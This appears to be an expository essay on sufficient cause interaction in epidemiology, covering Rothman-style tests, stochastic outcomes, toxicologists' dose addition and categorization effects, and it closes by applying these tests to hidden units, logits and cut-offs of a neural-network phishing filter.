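Researchers often draw causes as a graph without loops, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable's value depends on the variables with arrows into it and on an independent random term. A graph with arrows from smoking and the gene to cancer looks the same whether cancer needs both, either or exactly one of them.

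VanderWeele and Robins add this information by drawing each sufficient cause as a separate node. Arrows run into the node from its components, and it equals 1 only if all of them are present, so it works as an "and". Arrows also run from these nodes to the outcome, which works as an "or". They prove that the larger graph still obeys the usual rules for causal graphs if the sufficient causes together account for every occurrence of the outcome. The new nodes add no randomness, because their components fully determine them.

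The extra nodes represent facts about the data that the simpler graph leaves out. Suppose an outcome has two sufficient causes, one made up of E1 and E2 and the other of E3 and E4, and that each component is independently present in half the population. For anyone without the outcome, both "and" nodes equal 0. One third of these people have E1, whether or not they have E3. But none of those with E2 have E1, while half of those without E2 do. A graph with four arrows running straight into the outcome would give no reason to expect this difference.

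Such a drawing proves little on its own, because some set of sufficient causes always fits the potential outcomes. The background conditions that complete those causes may also be logical constructs that nobody could alter. VanderWeele and Robins therefore call a sufficient cause a "mechanism" only if its node corresponds to something one could, at least in principle, intervene on.

They illustrate the difference with two poisons. The first alone kills by heart failure, the second alone kills by respiratory failure, and together they interact to kill by damaging the nervous system. Only the third mechanism needs both poisons. But the victim would die from either poison, so the potential outcomes are the same as Eva's, and every test for synergism is negative in a population of such people. A graph with one node for each poison predicts the same deaths. As in Ben's case, telling the two graphs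 apart would require intervening on something else, such as by giving a drug that protects the nervous system.

The graphs can also be useful when a researcher assumes that two causes are *not* synergistic. VanderWeele and Robins discuss a simplified version of a study by Hudson and colleagues, which used 300 pairs of obese siblings to investigate whether manic-depressive disorder and binge eating have a common familial cause. Among pairs in which the first sibling had manic-depressive disorder, binge eating in that sibling was associated with manic-depressive disorder in the second.

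Suppose manic-depressive disorder and binge eating have no common familial cause. One sibling's manic-depressive disorder may then come from genes that the other sibling may share, or from stresses in the first sibling's own life that may also lead to binge eating. If none of these causes prevents either disorder, and no mechanism needs both the genes and the stress, then among people with manic-depressive disorder, those who had the stress are no more likely than others to have the genes. Their binge eating should then not be associated with manic-depressive disorder in their siblings. The data did show this association, so VanderWeele and Robins reject the hypothesis that there is no common familial cause. But if synergism between genes and stress is plausible, it could explain the same data without a common familial cause.

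### Doubts from cancer biology

Some epidemiologists have long been wary of drawing biological conclusions from interactions. *Statistical modeling of epidemiologic data* (1980) used smoking and asbestos as an example and warned that biological models are often difficult to distinguish, both because studies are inadequate and because researchers state their hypotheses about mechanisms imprecisely. Siemiatycki and Thomas (1981), in *Biological models and statistical interactions*, argued that inferring biological processes from statistical analyses can be misleading. Their example came from the multistage model of cancer, in which a cell goes through several changes before it becomes malignant.

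A small invented case shows why this model causes trouble. Suppose a cancer needs two changes. The first occurs in 10 per cent of people without a certain exposure and in 20 per cent with it. The second occurs in 10 per cent without another exposure and in 30 per cent with it. Neither exposure affects the other's stage, neither ever prevents a change, and the two changes occur independently. The risks are then

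p00 = 0.01, p10 = 0.02, p01 = 0.03, p11 = 0.06.

The general test gives 0.06 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.01, which is positive. Yet each exposure acts in the same way whether or not the other is present, and many biologists would say the two do not interact.

Now suppose both exposures act on the first change. It occurs in 10 per cent of people without either exposure, the first exposure causes it in another 10 per cent, and the second causes it in a further 20 per cent. The second change occurs in 10 per cent regardless of exposure. The single risks are again 0.02 and 0.03, but the joint risk is 0.04, so the additive contrast is zero. In these two examples, the test is positive only when the exposures act on different stages.

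The best reply is that the test correctly detects synergism in Rothman's sense. This is a narrower finding, because his definition does not require the two causes to meet or to act on the same thing. In the first population, 10 per cent of people need one exposure to go through the first change, and 20 per cent need the other to go through the second. The 2 per cent of people in both groups get cancer only with both exposures, so they are cases of synergism by his definition.

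Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "biologic interaction". In Pearce and Greenland's example, the risk of lung cancer with two exposures is 35 per 1,000, while adding the exposures' separate effects to the background risk would give 14. Epidemiologists had taken the excess of 21 per 1,000 as a measure of "synergy" or "biologic interaction". One textbook defined biologic interaction as the "interdependent operation" of causes, but Pearce and Greenland point out that it did not define this in biological terms.

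A positive result shows that some people who fall ill with both exposures would not have fallen ill with either one alone. It doesn't show whether the two exposures react chemically, drive successive stages of a cancer, or each remove one of the body's defences. Distinguishing between these mechanisms requires laboratory work.

### Determinism on paper and in the world

Even the narrower claim requires that a person has a fixed list of potential outcomes. Berzuini and Dawid (2013), in *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction*, question when that makes sense. They use a decision-theoretic approach that does not start from potential outcomes. They compare the outcome's distribution when someone sets the causes with its distribution when the causes arise by themselves, and examine which features stay the same.

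Berzuini and Dawid note that we can always write an outcome as a function of the two causes and some further variable U, by letting U be the person's list of potential outcomes and having the function select the entry that matches the causes. This formal determinism places no restriction on the world. *Deep* determinism requires U to be something real and measurable in principle, such as the condition of a person's arteries. They argue that it is meaningless to say that someone has D11 = 1 and D10 = D01 = 0 unless deep determinism holds.

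Assuming deep determinism, the 2013 paper defines one cause as *interfering* with another in producing an outcome if, in some context, one value of the first cause prevents the outcome whatever the value of the second, while at another value of the first, the second makes a difference. For binary causes, the four "and" types meet this definition. An earlier version, Berzuini and Dawid (2010), *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction between categorical and continuous variables*, also counted "exactly one cause" and "both causes or neither". Those two types do not fit the definition, because no single value of either cause rules out the outcome. The 2013 paper acknowledges that its definition leaves out cases in which one cause reverses the effect of the other. The definition therefore excludes the protein made from matching variants but includes the two blocking proteins,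 so even interference does not show that two causes act on the same molecule.

Interference can be one-way. Suppose heavy smoking always causes a cancer, while light smoking causes it only in people with a slow form of an enzyme. Not smoking prevents the cancer whichever form a person has, but neither form prevents it in heavy smokers. Smoking then interferes with the gene for the enzyme, but not vice versa. If we record smoking only as present or absent, we can't represent this asymmetry, even when it matters scientifically. For example, Berzuini and Dawid think it natural to say that an antiviral drug interferes with the effect of a virus, but not the reverse.

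They also reject the demand that a concept of interaction give the same answer however the outcome is coded. They hold that producing an event differs from preventing it, and that researchers should say which one interests them. This is a reasonable position for anyone who wants to learn about mechanisms. The two blocking proteins look like one joint mechanism or two separate ones depending on whether we ask about the trait or its absence.

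Requiring deep determinism limits which effects we can study when an intermediate is partly random. Berzuini and Dawid analyse a study of heart attacks between the ages of 40 and 45. The two causes are having two copies of a genetic variant and taking no strenuous exercise, and both may also affect body mass. Their medical experts were willing to believe that a measurable set of conditions makes a heart attack inevitable, but not that such a set determines body mass, which also depends on a person's psychology and surroundings. If chance affects body mass, then no prior facts determine whether a given person would have a heart attack under each setting of the causes. Berzuini and Dawid conclude that we can study only the *direct* effects of the two causes, meaning their effects with body mass held fixed.

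The result depends on how they handled body mass. When they treated it as fully determined and ignored it, RERI was 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.4 to 1.3. When they limited the analysis to matched pairs where both people had a body mass index below 25, RERI was about 1, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.85. They call this strong evidence of a more than additive effect, and suggest that exercise may remove part of the variant's effect on the heart that does not pass through body mass.

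There are two reasons for caution. First, the interval lies above 0, the threshold for the monotonic test, but not above 1, the threshold for the general test, so the finding relies on the assumption that neither cause ever prevents a heart attack. Second, selecting lean people can create confounding. Someone who has the variant, takes no exercise and is still lean probably has something else keeping their weight down, and if that also affects the heart, it distorts the comparison. Berzuini and Dawid advise caution because their conclusion assumes no such confounding between body mass and heart attacks.

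Berzuini and Dawid (2013) later dropped the requirement of determinism. In *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, they define interaction in terms of probabilities and extend the definition to cases where someone holds fixed an intermediate variable between a cause and the outcome. They prove that interaction with the intermediate set to some value is equivalent to interaction among people who happen to have that value, as long as the outcome depends on the intermediate in the same way whether it is set or occurs naturally. For example, a study of naturally lean people can replace an experiment that keeps everyone lean only if being naturally lean and being made lean affect the heart in the same way.

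## Random outcomes and graded doses

So far, we have assumed that each person has four fixed potential outcomes and that each cause is either present or absent. But some diseases may depend on chance, and people smoke and drink in different amounts. Allowing for chance changes what a positive result means but leaves the general test valid. Varying amounts are a bigger problem, because a single chemical taken in two doses can pass all three tests.

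### A chance of illness in each setting

Suppose Finn smokes and has the slow variant, which gives him a 30 per cent chance of bladder cancer, and no fact about him determines whether he gets it. He then has four chances of cancer instead of four fixed outcomes: q11 with both causes, q10 with smoking alone, q01 with the variant alone and q00 with neither. *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) studies this setting, in which outcomes vary by chance for the same person as well as between people. Fixed potential outcomes are the special case where every chance is 0 or 1.

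The four population risks are now averages of these chances. A p11 of 0.30 could mean that 30 people in 100 are certain to fall ill with both causes and the rest are certain not to, or that everyone, like Finn, has a 0.30 chance.

Sufficient causes can be random too. As Beckers (2025) explains in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, VanderWeele and Robins attach a random variable R to each sufficient cause. R is 1 if the set of conditions produces the outcome in this person on this occasion and 0 if it fails, so a complete set doesn't have to work every time. The causes under study must not affect R. For example, smoking can complete a set of conditions, but it can't change the chance that the complete set works.

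VanderWeele and Robins prove that the conditions for detecting a sufficient cause interaction still suffice in this setting. For the general test, the reason is simple. Suppose none of a person's mechanisms needs both causes. Any mechanism that can work with both present could then also work with X1 alone or with X2 alone. The chance that a mechanism of the first sort works is at most q10, and for the second sort it is at most q01. The chance that at least one of them works can't exceed the sum, so

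q11 ≤ q10 + q01.

If p11 is greater than p10 + p01, the same must be true for at least one person, and that person has a mechanism that needs both causes.

With the earlier risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20, the general test gave 0.09, which meant that at least 9 people in 100 needed both causes if outcomes were deterministic. If outcomes are random, the result means instead that the chance of a joint mechanism working, averaged over the population, is at least 0.09. An average of 0.09 could reflect a certainty for 9 people in 100 or a 9 per cent chance for everybody.

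Berzuini and Dawid doubt that this approach covers cases where the causes affect the probability of a random intermediate event, as in the earlier example where smoking makes a mutation more likely.

They also ask whether a person's actual outcome is the one that person would have had if someone had set the causes to the same values. The argument for the general test doesn't depend on the answer, because it compares only chances.

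### Whether a random case needed both causes

Saying that a *particular* case needed both causes is harder. Beckers cites a Russian roulette example from Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which someone must spin and fire either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each holding one bullet. If the two spins are independent, the chance that the six-chamber gun would kill him and the seven-chamber gun would not is 1/6 × 6/7, or 1/7. If instead the six-chamber gun would kill him whenever the seven-chamber gun would, the chance is 1/6 − 1/7, or 1/42. No experiment can decide between these figures, because nobody can fire both guns on the same occasion.

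Beckers argues for treating the two spins as independent when a model includes every real cause of the outcome, because nothing else could link them. He thinks such a complete model is most realistic for systems people have built, such as a neural network that samples its output. Dawid had made a similar proposal earlier, as had Robins and Greenland.

When draws are independent, Ada's pattern can appear even if the gene doesn't change the chance of cancer. Suppose a smoker has a 0.5 chance of cancer with either enzyme, and would certainly stay well if he did not smoke. With independent draws, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that he would fall ill with both causes and stay well with smoking alone. Read literally, the theorem on sufficient cause interactions then requires a mechanism that needs both smoking and the gene. But one mechanism that needs only smoking, and works half the time,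 accounts for all four chances. The general test avoids this mistake, since it gives 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.

This affects claims about individual cases. The earlier minimum of 64 per cent for the Norwegian lung cancer cases holds however the draws are linked. But if every man had the same chances and the draws were independent, the figure would be 98 per cent. Much of the increase would come from luck on a second draw and would give a court no evidence about how smoke and asbestos work together.

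The monotonic test also needs more care. Suppose everyone has a 0.50 chance of the outcome with neither cause, 0.50 with either one alone and 0.75 with both. Neither cause ever lowers anyone's chance, and the additive contrast is 0.25. Yet three independent mechanisms, each of which works half the time, would produce these chances:

- one needs X1;
- one needs X2;
- one needs the absence of both.

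With both causes present, the chance that the first two mechanisms both fail is 0.25, so the chance of the outcome is 0.75. The positive contrast is misleading because no mechanism needs both causes. The monotonic test requires the assumption that no mechanism needs the absence of a cause. Assuming only that neither cause ever lowers anyone's chance of the outcome isn't enough.

Berzuini and Dawid would count these numbers as an interaction, because they define "no interaction" by the chances themselves. They imagine two players who each try to knock down a pin. If neither player's performance depends on the size of the other's ball, the chance that both pins stay up is the product of the two chances of missing. Writing s for the chance of escaping the outcome, they find an interaction when

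s11 × s00 < s10 × s01.

In the example, 0.25 × 0.50 is less than 0.50 × 0.50. The second cause makes the first more effective at reducing the chance of escape. This is a weaker finding than showing that a mechanism needs both causes.

This weaker finding requires only that neither cause lowers anyone's chance of the outcome. Suppose the first cause alone multiplies the chance of escape by a fraction a, and the second alone multiplies it by a fraction b. Without an interaction, s11 is at least s00 × a × b, so the additive contrast is at most −s00 × (1 − a) × (1 − b), which is never positive. A positive contrast therefore proves an interaction in Berzuini and Dawid's sense. They hold that whether an outcome counts as random depends on the level of description. A detailed enough account of sperm and egg might predict an embryo's sex, but for most purposes it is better to treat the sex as a coin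 toss.

### One chemical in two half doses

Graded doses are harder to handle than random outcomes because they complicate the causes themselves. The difficulty is clearest when the "two" causes are the same substance.

Suppose a poison acts at a single site in the body, and a total dose d makes a proportion

d² / (1 + d²)

of people ill. Two tablets each contain 0.5 units of it. X1 is taking the first tablet and X2 is taking the second.

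| Tablets taken | Total dose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0.5 | 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20 |
| second only | 0.5 | 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20 |
| both | 1 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |

The singular test, the strictest of the three inequalities, gives 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.20 − 0 = 0.10. This result is positive, so some people would fall ill only if they took both tablets.

That conclusion is true. Suppose each person has a fixed tolerance and falls ill when the total dose reaches it. The 20 per cent with a tolerance of 0.5 or less would fall ill from either tablet alone, so they are of Eva's type. Another 30 per cent have a tolerance between 0.5 and 1, so they would stay well after one tablet and fall ill after two, like Ada. The test shows only that at least 10 per cent are of Ada's type, because it subtracts the people of Eva's type twice, once for each tablet.

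But these people's total dose has only crossed a threshold. The tablets don't react with each other, and neither changes how the body handles the other. The excess comes entirely from the shape of the curve, which is steeper between 0.5 and 1 than between 0 and 0.5. With the curve d / (1 + d), the risk would be one third for each tablet alone and one half for both together, so the same tablets would look antagonistic.

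We could also drop the tolerances and give everyone the same chances of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50. The stochastic version of the general test would then imply a mechanism that needs both tablets and has at least a 10 per cent chance of working in each person. There would be no separate group of people who need both, but the same curve would still cause the excess.

The positive test therefore correctly shows that both tablets are needed, but it gives no reason to think they contribute in different ways. Someone deciding whether to hand out a second tablet only has to know that both are required. A biologist looking for a reaction between two different causes would not find one, because both tablets contain the same chemical.

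### What toxicologists expect from a mixture

Howard and Webster recount that Rothman, in a similar thought experiment in 1974, treated successive doses of one agent as distinct causes and concluded that they interact unless risk rises in a straight line with dose. Toxicologists draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same case, the sham combination described earlier. They regard the dose-response curve as a property of the substance, so an additive standard must be wrong if it implies synergism between two identical tablets.

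Their alternative is *dose addition*, which pharmacologists often call Loewe additivity. It adds up doses instead of risks. Let A be the amount of the first substance that would produce a certain effect by itself, and B the corresponding amount of the second. Doses a and b do not interact if together they produce that effect when

a/A + b/B = 1.

One unit of the poison gives a risk of 0.50, so A and B are both 1 for that risk. The two tablets give 0.5/1 + 0.5/1 = 1, which means no interaction. The same formula works for different substances that act in the same way but differ in strength. Toxicologists use a version of it for dioxins, converting each chemical into an equivalent amount of a reference chemical.

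For substances that act in different ways, toxicologists use *response independence*, which goes back to Chester Bliss's work of 1939. It multiplies the chances of staying well, like the earlier definition based on independent pathways. With no background risk, the joint risk is

p11 = p10 + p01 − p10 × p01.

The three standards give different answers for the tablets.

| Standard of no interaction | Expected risk with both tablets | Verdict on a risk of 0.50 |
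|---|---|---|
| Additive risks | 0.40 | synergism |
| Response independence | 0.36 | synergism |
| Dose addition | 0.50 | no interaction |

Adding effects and adding doses can give very different predictions. Howard and Webster describe a study in which Silva and colleagues tested eight oestrogen-like chemicals on yeast, each in an amount that had little or no visible effect by itself. The mixture had a strong effect, about 20 times the sum of the separate effects, but dose addition predicted it accurately. An epidemiologist's test would show strong synergism here, even though the chemicals all act like weak versions of the same hormone.

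The weakness of the toxicologists' approach is that someone has to choose the standard first. Dose addition is appropriate for substances that act similarly, and Howard and Webster acknowledge that toxicologists still debate what "similar" means. A researcher who already knew that two exposures worked through one site would have much less need for a test of mechanism. A curved dose-response relationship can also reflect a real interaction between doses. When haemoglobin binds one oxygen molecule, it changes shape and makes its other binding sites more available, so one dose of a substance does affect what the next can do.

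Varying the doses can help distinguish cases that look the same from four risks alone. If the two tablets contain the same poison, doubling the dose of the first should have the same effect as adding the second. Yellow shanks in fowl are different, because doubling the yellow corn will not produce them in a bird without the genes. Toxicologists extend this idea by plotting all the combinations of two doses that produce the same effect. Under dose addition, these combinations lie on a downward-sloping straight line. However, Howard and Webster warn that a population of two types of people with different sensitivities may not fit dose addition even if each type does.

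### Choosing the levels

A researcher applying the tests to a graded exposure has to decide which amount counts as absent and which as present, and the result can depend on this choice. The next table uses the earlier poison example, with the same two levels for each of two sources.

| "Absent" | "Present" | Risk with neither | Risk with one | Risk with both | General test | Additive contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
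| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.31 | −0.11 |

When people start with none of the poison, the sources pass the general test as long as each dose is below about 0.71 units. Each source adds 0.5 units in both the second and fourth rows, but the sources look antagonistic in the fourth row because people there already get some of the poison from both.

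Ada's response type depends on the two doses as well as on her tolerance. If her tolerance is 0.8, two doses of 0.3 would not make her ill even together, two doses of 0.5 would make her ill only together, and either of two doses of 0.9 would make her ill alone.

In the table, everyone counted as exposed gets the same dose. Many studies choose a cut-off and merge everyone above it, and this merging can create an interaction where none exists. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* gives an invented example with two sexes and four levels of an exposure. The risks at the four levels are 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent for both sexes, so sex makes no difference. But one sex has 400, 300, 200 and 100 people at these levels, and the other has 100, 200, 300 and 400. If we merge the lower two levels and the upper two, the risk ratio between high and low exposure is 2.33 for the first sex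 and 2.14 for the second.

The additive contrast happens to be zero in that example. But if the risk at the top level were 30 per cent instead of 20, the contrast after merging would be 0.024, and the monotonic test would be positive for a "cause" that has no effect on anyone. This happens because one sex has more people near the top of each merged group, so merging makes the exact dose a confounder.

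Berzuini and Dawid prove that, under certain conditions, a positive contrast at any pair of cut-offs implies an interaction in their sense between some levels of the two exposures, though it doesn't show which levels. The proof assumes that there is no confounding, that a higher dose of either exposure never makes illness less likely, and that the two exposures occur independently of each other. It also requires a technical condition. The example of the two sexes doesn't meet the independence condition, because sex and exposure are associated.

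### Exposures with three levels

A researcher can also keep more than two exposure levels, but the number of possible mechanisms grows quickly. Lee counts four combinations of levels and nine classes of sufficient cause for two binary exposures, and nine combinations and 16 classes for two exposures with three levels each.

"Needing both" can also mean two things when exposures have more than two levels. *Sufficient cause interactions for categorical and ordinal exposures with three levels* (Vanderweele, 2010) calls an interaction *weak* if a mechanism works at certain levels of the two exposures but not when one or the other takes *some* other level. The interaction is *strong* if the mechanism does not work when one or the other takes *any* other level. Binary exposures have only one other level, so the two definitions are then the same.

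Suppose each tablet now comes in strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1. A person with a tolerance of 0.8 falls ill from two tablets of 0.5 but stays well if either tablet's strength drops to 0. This response fits the weak pattern. It does not fit the strong pattern, because the person also falls ill if either strength rises to 1.

Even the strong pattern doesn't rule out a shared site. About 11 per cent of people have a tolerance between 1.5 and 2, so with the strengths listed, only two full tablets would make them ill. If we add a strength of 2 to the list, one tablet of that strength makes them ill, and the strong pattern disappears.

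Outcomes can also have more than two levels. Zaidi and VanderWeele (2021), in *Sufficient Cause Interactions for Categorical and Ordinal Outcomes*, derive tests for this case, some of which have no counterpart in the binary model. A study could then record death from a clot and death from a bleed separately, instead of merging them as in the example of the two drugs.

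## Testing two inputs of a neural network

An artificial neural network turns a list of input numbers into an output through layers of simple *hidden units*. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. With two inputs, the value of a unit is

h = φ(w1x1 + w2x2 + b),

where w1 and w2 are the weights, b is the constant and φ is the nonlinear function. The simplest φ is a threshold, which gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 if it isn't. Another common choice is the *rectifier*, which leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs are good enough, so even the people who train a network generally don't know how it arrives at them.

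Suppose a network screens emails for phishing. X1 is 1 if the email contains a link, X2 is 1 if it asks for a password, and D is 1 if the network flags it. As with smoking and NAT2, we can ask whether the network flags some emails only because they contain both a link and a password request.

### From people to contexts

The rest of the message is the *context*. It stays fixed while we add or remove the link and the password request, and it takes the place of the person.

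| Epidemiology | Phishing filter |
|---|---|
| a person | a context, meaning everything else in the message |
| smoking and the slow variant | a link and a request for a password |
| whether the person would fall ill in a given setting | whether the network flags that version of the message |
| a population | all the messages the filter might receive |
| background conditions | properties of the context, such as an unknown sender |

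We can observe at most one of a person's four potential outcomes, but we can write all four versions of a message, run the network on each and record D11, D10, D01 and D00. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point with arbitrary precision. Confounding is also not a problem, because the four versions share one context.

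This precision has a small exception, because computers round numbers and the rounding can depend on how many inputs they process at once. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, repeated some measurements on small language models with a different batch size and a different way of running the model. The scores changed by up to 0.125 in one model and up to 0.5 in another. A researcher should therefore distrust an outcome that depends on a very small difference in score.

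Being able to run all four versions makes the inequalities unnecessary for the contexts we test. Suppose we try 1,000 messages and find that the network flags

- 120 only if they contain both features;
- 200 if they contain either feature;
- 100 whenever they contain a link;
- 580 under no circumstances.

The four rates are p11 = 0.42, p10 = 0.30, p01 = 0.20 and p00 = 0. The general test gives 0.42 − 0.30 − 0.20 = −0.08, so the rates alone give no evidence of synergism. The lists of outcomes, however, show 120 clear cases of synergism. If the 1,000 messages are a random sample, we can estimate that about 10 to 14 per cent of all messages would show this pattern.

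The inequalities are still useful when nobody has run each context in all four versions. An outsider might have only the filter's published error rates, or logs in which each message appears in only one version. If the messages are as their senders wrote them, confounding is also a problem again, because messages that ask for passwords may differ from others in many other ways.

We must also specify what "absent" means. We could set X2 to 0 by deleting the request for a password or by replacing it with a request for a phone number, and the network may respond differently to the two. Yavuz's experiments show how much this choice can matter, although they changed hidden units instead of inputs. Yavuz selected 12 units in a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent.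 Replacing their values with their values on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly varied from question to question.

When we test a language model, we must also decide how to pick the next token (a word or part of a word). As Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain, the model returns a probability for every possible next token, and a surrounding system turns these probabilities into text. If the system always picks the most probable token, each version of the input has a fixed outcome. If it picks at random, each version has a chance of producing the outcome, as in Finn's case, but here we can calculate all four chances exactly. The general test can then show synergism in a single context.

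### Three networks that compute "and"

Imagine three filters that each flag a message only if it contains both a link and a request for a password. All their units use thresholds.

- **The joint-unit network** has one hidden unit, which is 1 if x1 + x2 is above 1.5. The network flags the message when this unit is 1.
- **The summing network** has two hidden units. One is 1 if there is a link, and the other is 1 if there is a password request. The network flags the message when their sum is above 1.5.
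- **The blocking network** also has two hidden units, but each is 1 until its feature arrives and then drops to 0. The network flags the message when their sum is below 0.5.

| Message contains | Joint unit | Summing units | Blocking units | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| link only | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| password request only | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
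| neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Every context is of Ada's type in all three networks, so the general, monotonic and singular tests each give 1, the largest possible value. These results correctly indicate that flagging requires both features. But the tests use only the last column, so they can't show which of the three networks we have. Only the joint-unit network has a hidden unit that responds to both features.

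We can learn more by fixing the value of a hidden unit. If we hold the joint unit at 1, its network flags every message. If we hold the summing network's link unit at 1, that network flags exactly the messages that ask for a password. Holding the blocking network's link unit at 0 has the same effect, so this experiment distinguishes the joint-unit network from the other two but not those two from each other.

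The blocking network's rule can be rewritten as the summing network's rule. If h1 and h2 are the blocking units, substituting g1 = 1 − h1 and g2 = 1 − h2 turns the condition h1 + h2 < 0.5 into g1 + g2 > 1.5. Whether a unit "produces" or "blocks" the output is therefore partly a matter of coding, as it was with the slow and fast forms of NAT2. But if someone deletes the hidden units, which amounts to setting them to 0, the summing network flags nothing and the blocking network flags everything.

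Lowering the joint unit's threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 makes the unit compute "or", though it still receives both features with the same weights. The outcomes are D11 = D10 = D01 = 1 and D00 = 0, which is Eva's type, and the general test gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This network has no synergism in flagging messages, even though the joint unit responds to both features. The summing network has synergism but no hidden unit that responds to both, so neither property implies the other.

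Changing the context can have the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose x3 is 1 when the sender is unknown and 0 otherwise, and the joint unit outputs 1 if x1 + x2 + x3 is above 1.5. The network then flags a message from a known sender only if it contains both features, while either feature is enough if the sender is unknown. So one unit with fixed weights produces Ada's pattern in some contexts and Eva's in others. One context with Ada's pattern is enough to establish a sufficient cause interaction, but we can't assume that the next message will show it.

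Large models may even use different parts of the network in different contexts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual search for one set of parts per task, because a model may process examples of the same task through different mechanisms. Sets of parts found with one variant of a task often reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on another variant. A study of two input features should therefore report how many contexts show each response type, and which ones.

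### Where the two inputs have to meet

In the summing network, the effects of the two features first interact at the output threshold. Without that threshold, the output is the sum of the two units, which is 2 with both features, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. The additive contrast is then 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

The same thing happens in any network whose output is a plain weighted sum of its last layer, as long as no hidden unit depends on both features. To prove this, fix the context and divide the units in the last layer into two groups. The first group contains every unit that depends on X1, and the second contains all the others. No unit in the first group depends on X2, because then it would depend on both features. No unit in the second group depends on X1. The first group therefore adds some amount f(x1) to the output and the second adds some amount g(x2), so

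y = b + f(x1) + g(x2).

The additive contrast is

[f(1) + g(1)] − [f(1) + g(0)] − [f(0) + g(1)] + [f(0) + g(0)] = 0.

Each term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The constant b also cancels, because it is in all four outputs, two of which are added and two subtracted. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) proves the general version for any number of interacting features. If the contrast of the output is not zero, at least one hidden unit must receive both features, either directly or through earlier units.

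We can draw a stronger conclusion about mechanism here than we could from the risks of bladder cancer, because we know that the last step of the network is a sum. Nobody knows as much about how a body combines the effects of smoking and a slow enzyme.

We seldom learn anything new about a trained network from this result. Almost all the weights are usually nonzero, so nearly every unit in the first hidden layer receives every input. As Tsang and colleagues note, we would then have to treat all features as possibly interacting. Language models also rescale all the units in a layer together, so any two features share another nonlinear step.

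The converse is false, because two features can share a nonlinear unit without interacting. Consider a rectifier unit that receives both features with a weight of 1, plus an amount c from the context:

h = max(0, x1 + x2 + c).

| Amount from context, c | Both | Link only | Password request only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
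| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rectifier is a straight line on either side of zero, so it creates an interaction only when some of the four totals are above zero and others are below. The unit behaves like a plain sum in the first row of the table, where all the totals are positive, and like a constant in the last row, where they are all negative.

Later layers can also cancel an interaction. Tsang and colleagues give the example of two units that receive the same total with opposite signs, followed by a subtraction:

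max(0, w1x1 + w2x2) − max(0, −w1x1 − w2x2) = w1x1 + w2x2.

With w1 = 2 and w2 = −1, each of the two units has a contrast of −1, so subtracting one from the other leaves zero. Tsang and colleagues consider such exact cancellation highly unlikely, because training would have to give the two units precisely matching weights. Units that stay on one side of zero are much more common, so a shared unit is weak evidence of interaction in any particular context.

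### Logits, probabilities and cut-offs

Many networks first compute a score called a *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number, and then convert it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−logit).

Suppose the phishing filter starts from a logit of −3, and each feature adds 2.

| Message contains | Logit | Probability | Flag if above 0.5 | Flag if above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
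| neither | −3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| link only | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| password request only | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |

The logits are exactly additive, since 1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−3) = 0, but the probabilities have an additive contrast of 0.24 and pass both the general test (0.19) and the singular test (0.15). A network could produce these numbers with one hidden unit for the link and another for the password request, in which case the only nonlinear step the two features share would be the conversion to a probability.

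This is the same problem as with the two poison tablets. Each feature adds two units to the same quantity, the logit, and the curve that converts the logit to a probability is steeper between −1 and 1 than between −3 and −1. The example also resembles a logistic regression with no interaction term, because adding 2 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

If the filter gives a yes-or-no answer, the cut-off matters just as much. The context is of Ada's type at a cut-off of 0.5, but of Eva's type at 0.1. At 0.9 the network would never flag the message, and at 0.01 it would always flag it. Someone who lowers the cut-off to catch more phishing could therefore make the synergism disappear without changing the network's weights.

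Applying the tests directly to logits does not solve the problem, because the general and singular tests rely on an outcome of 0 meaning that nothing happened, and a logit of 0 does not mean that. In a language model, adding 10 to the logits of all tokens changes no probabilities. But if the four logits above were for one token, the addition would change D11 − D10 − D01 from 3 to −7. Only the additive contrast would stay the same, because the added amounts cancel out.

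The right scale depends on the question. If the filter deletes every message it flags, the recipient cares whether the message arrives, and the filter's actual cut-off is part of the system. The logit is more useful for finding where the network combines the two features, because the step just before it is a sum. A positive result that appears only for probabilities may come entirely from the final conversion of the logit to a probability.

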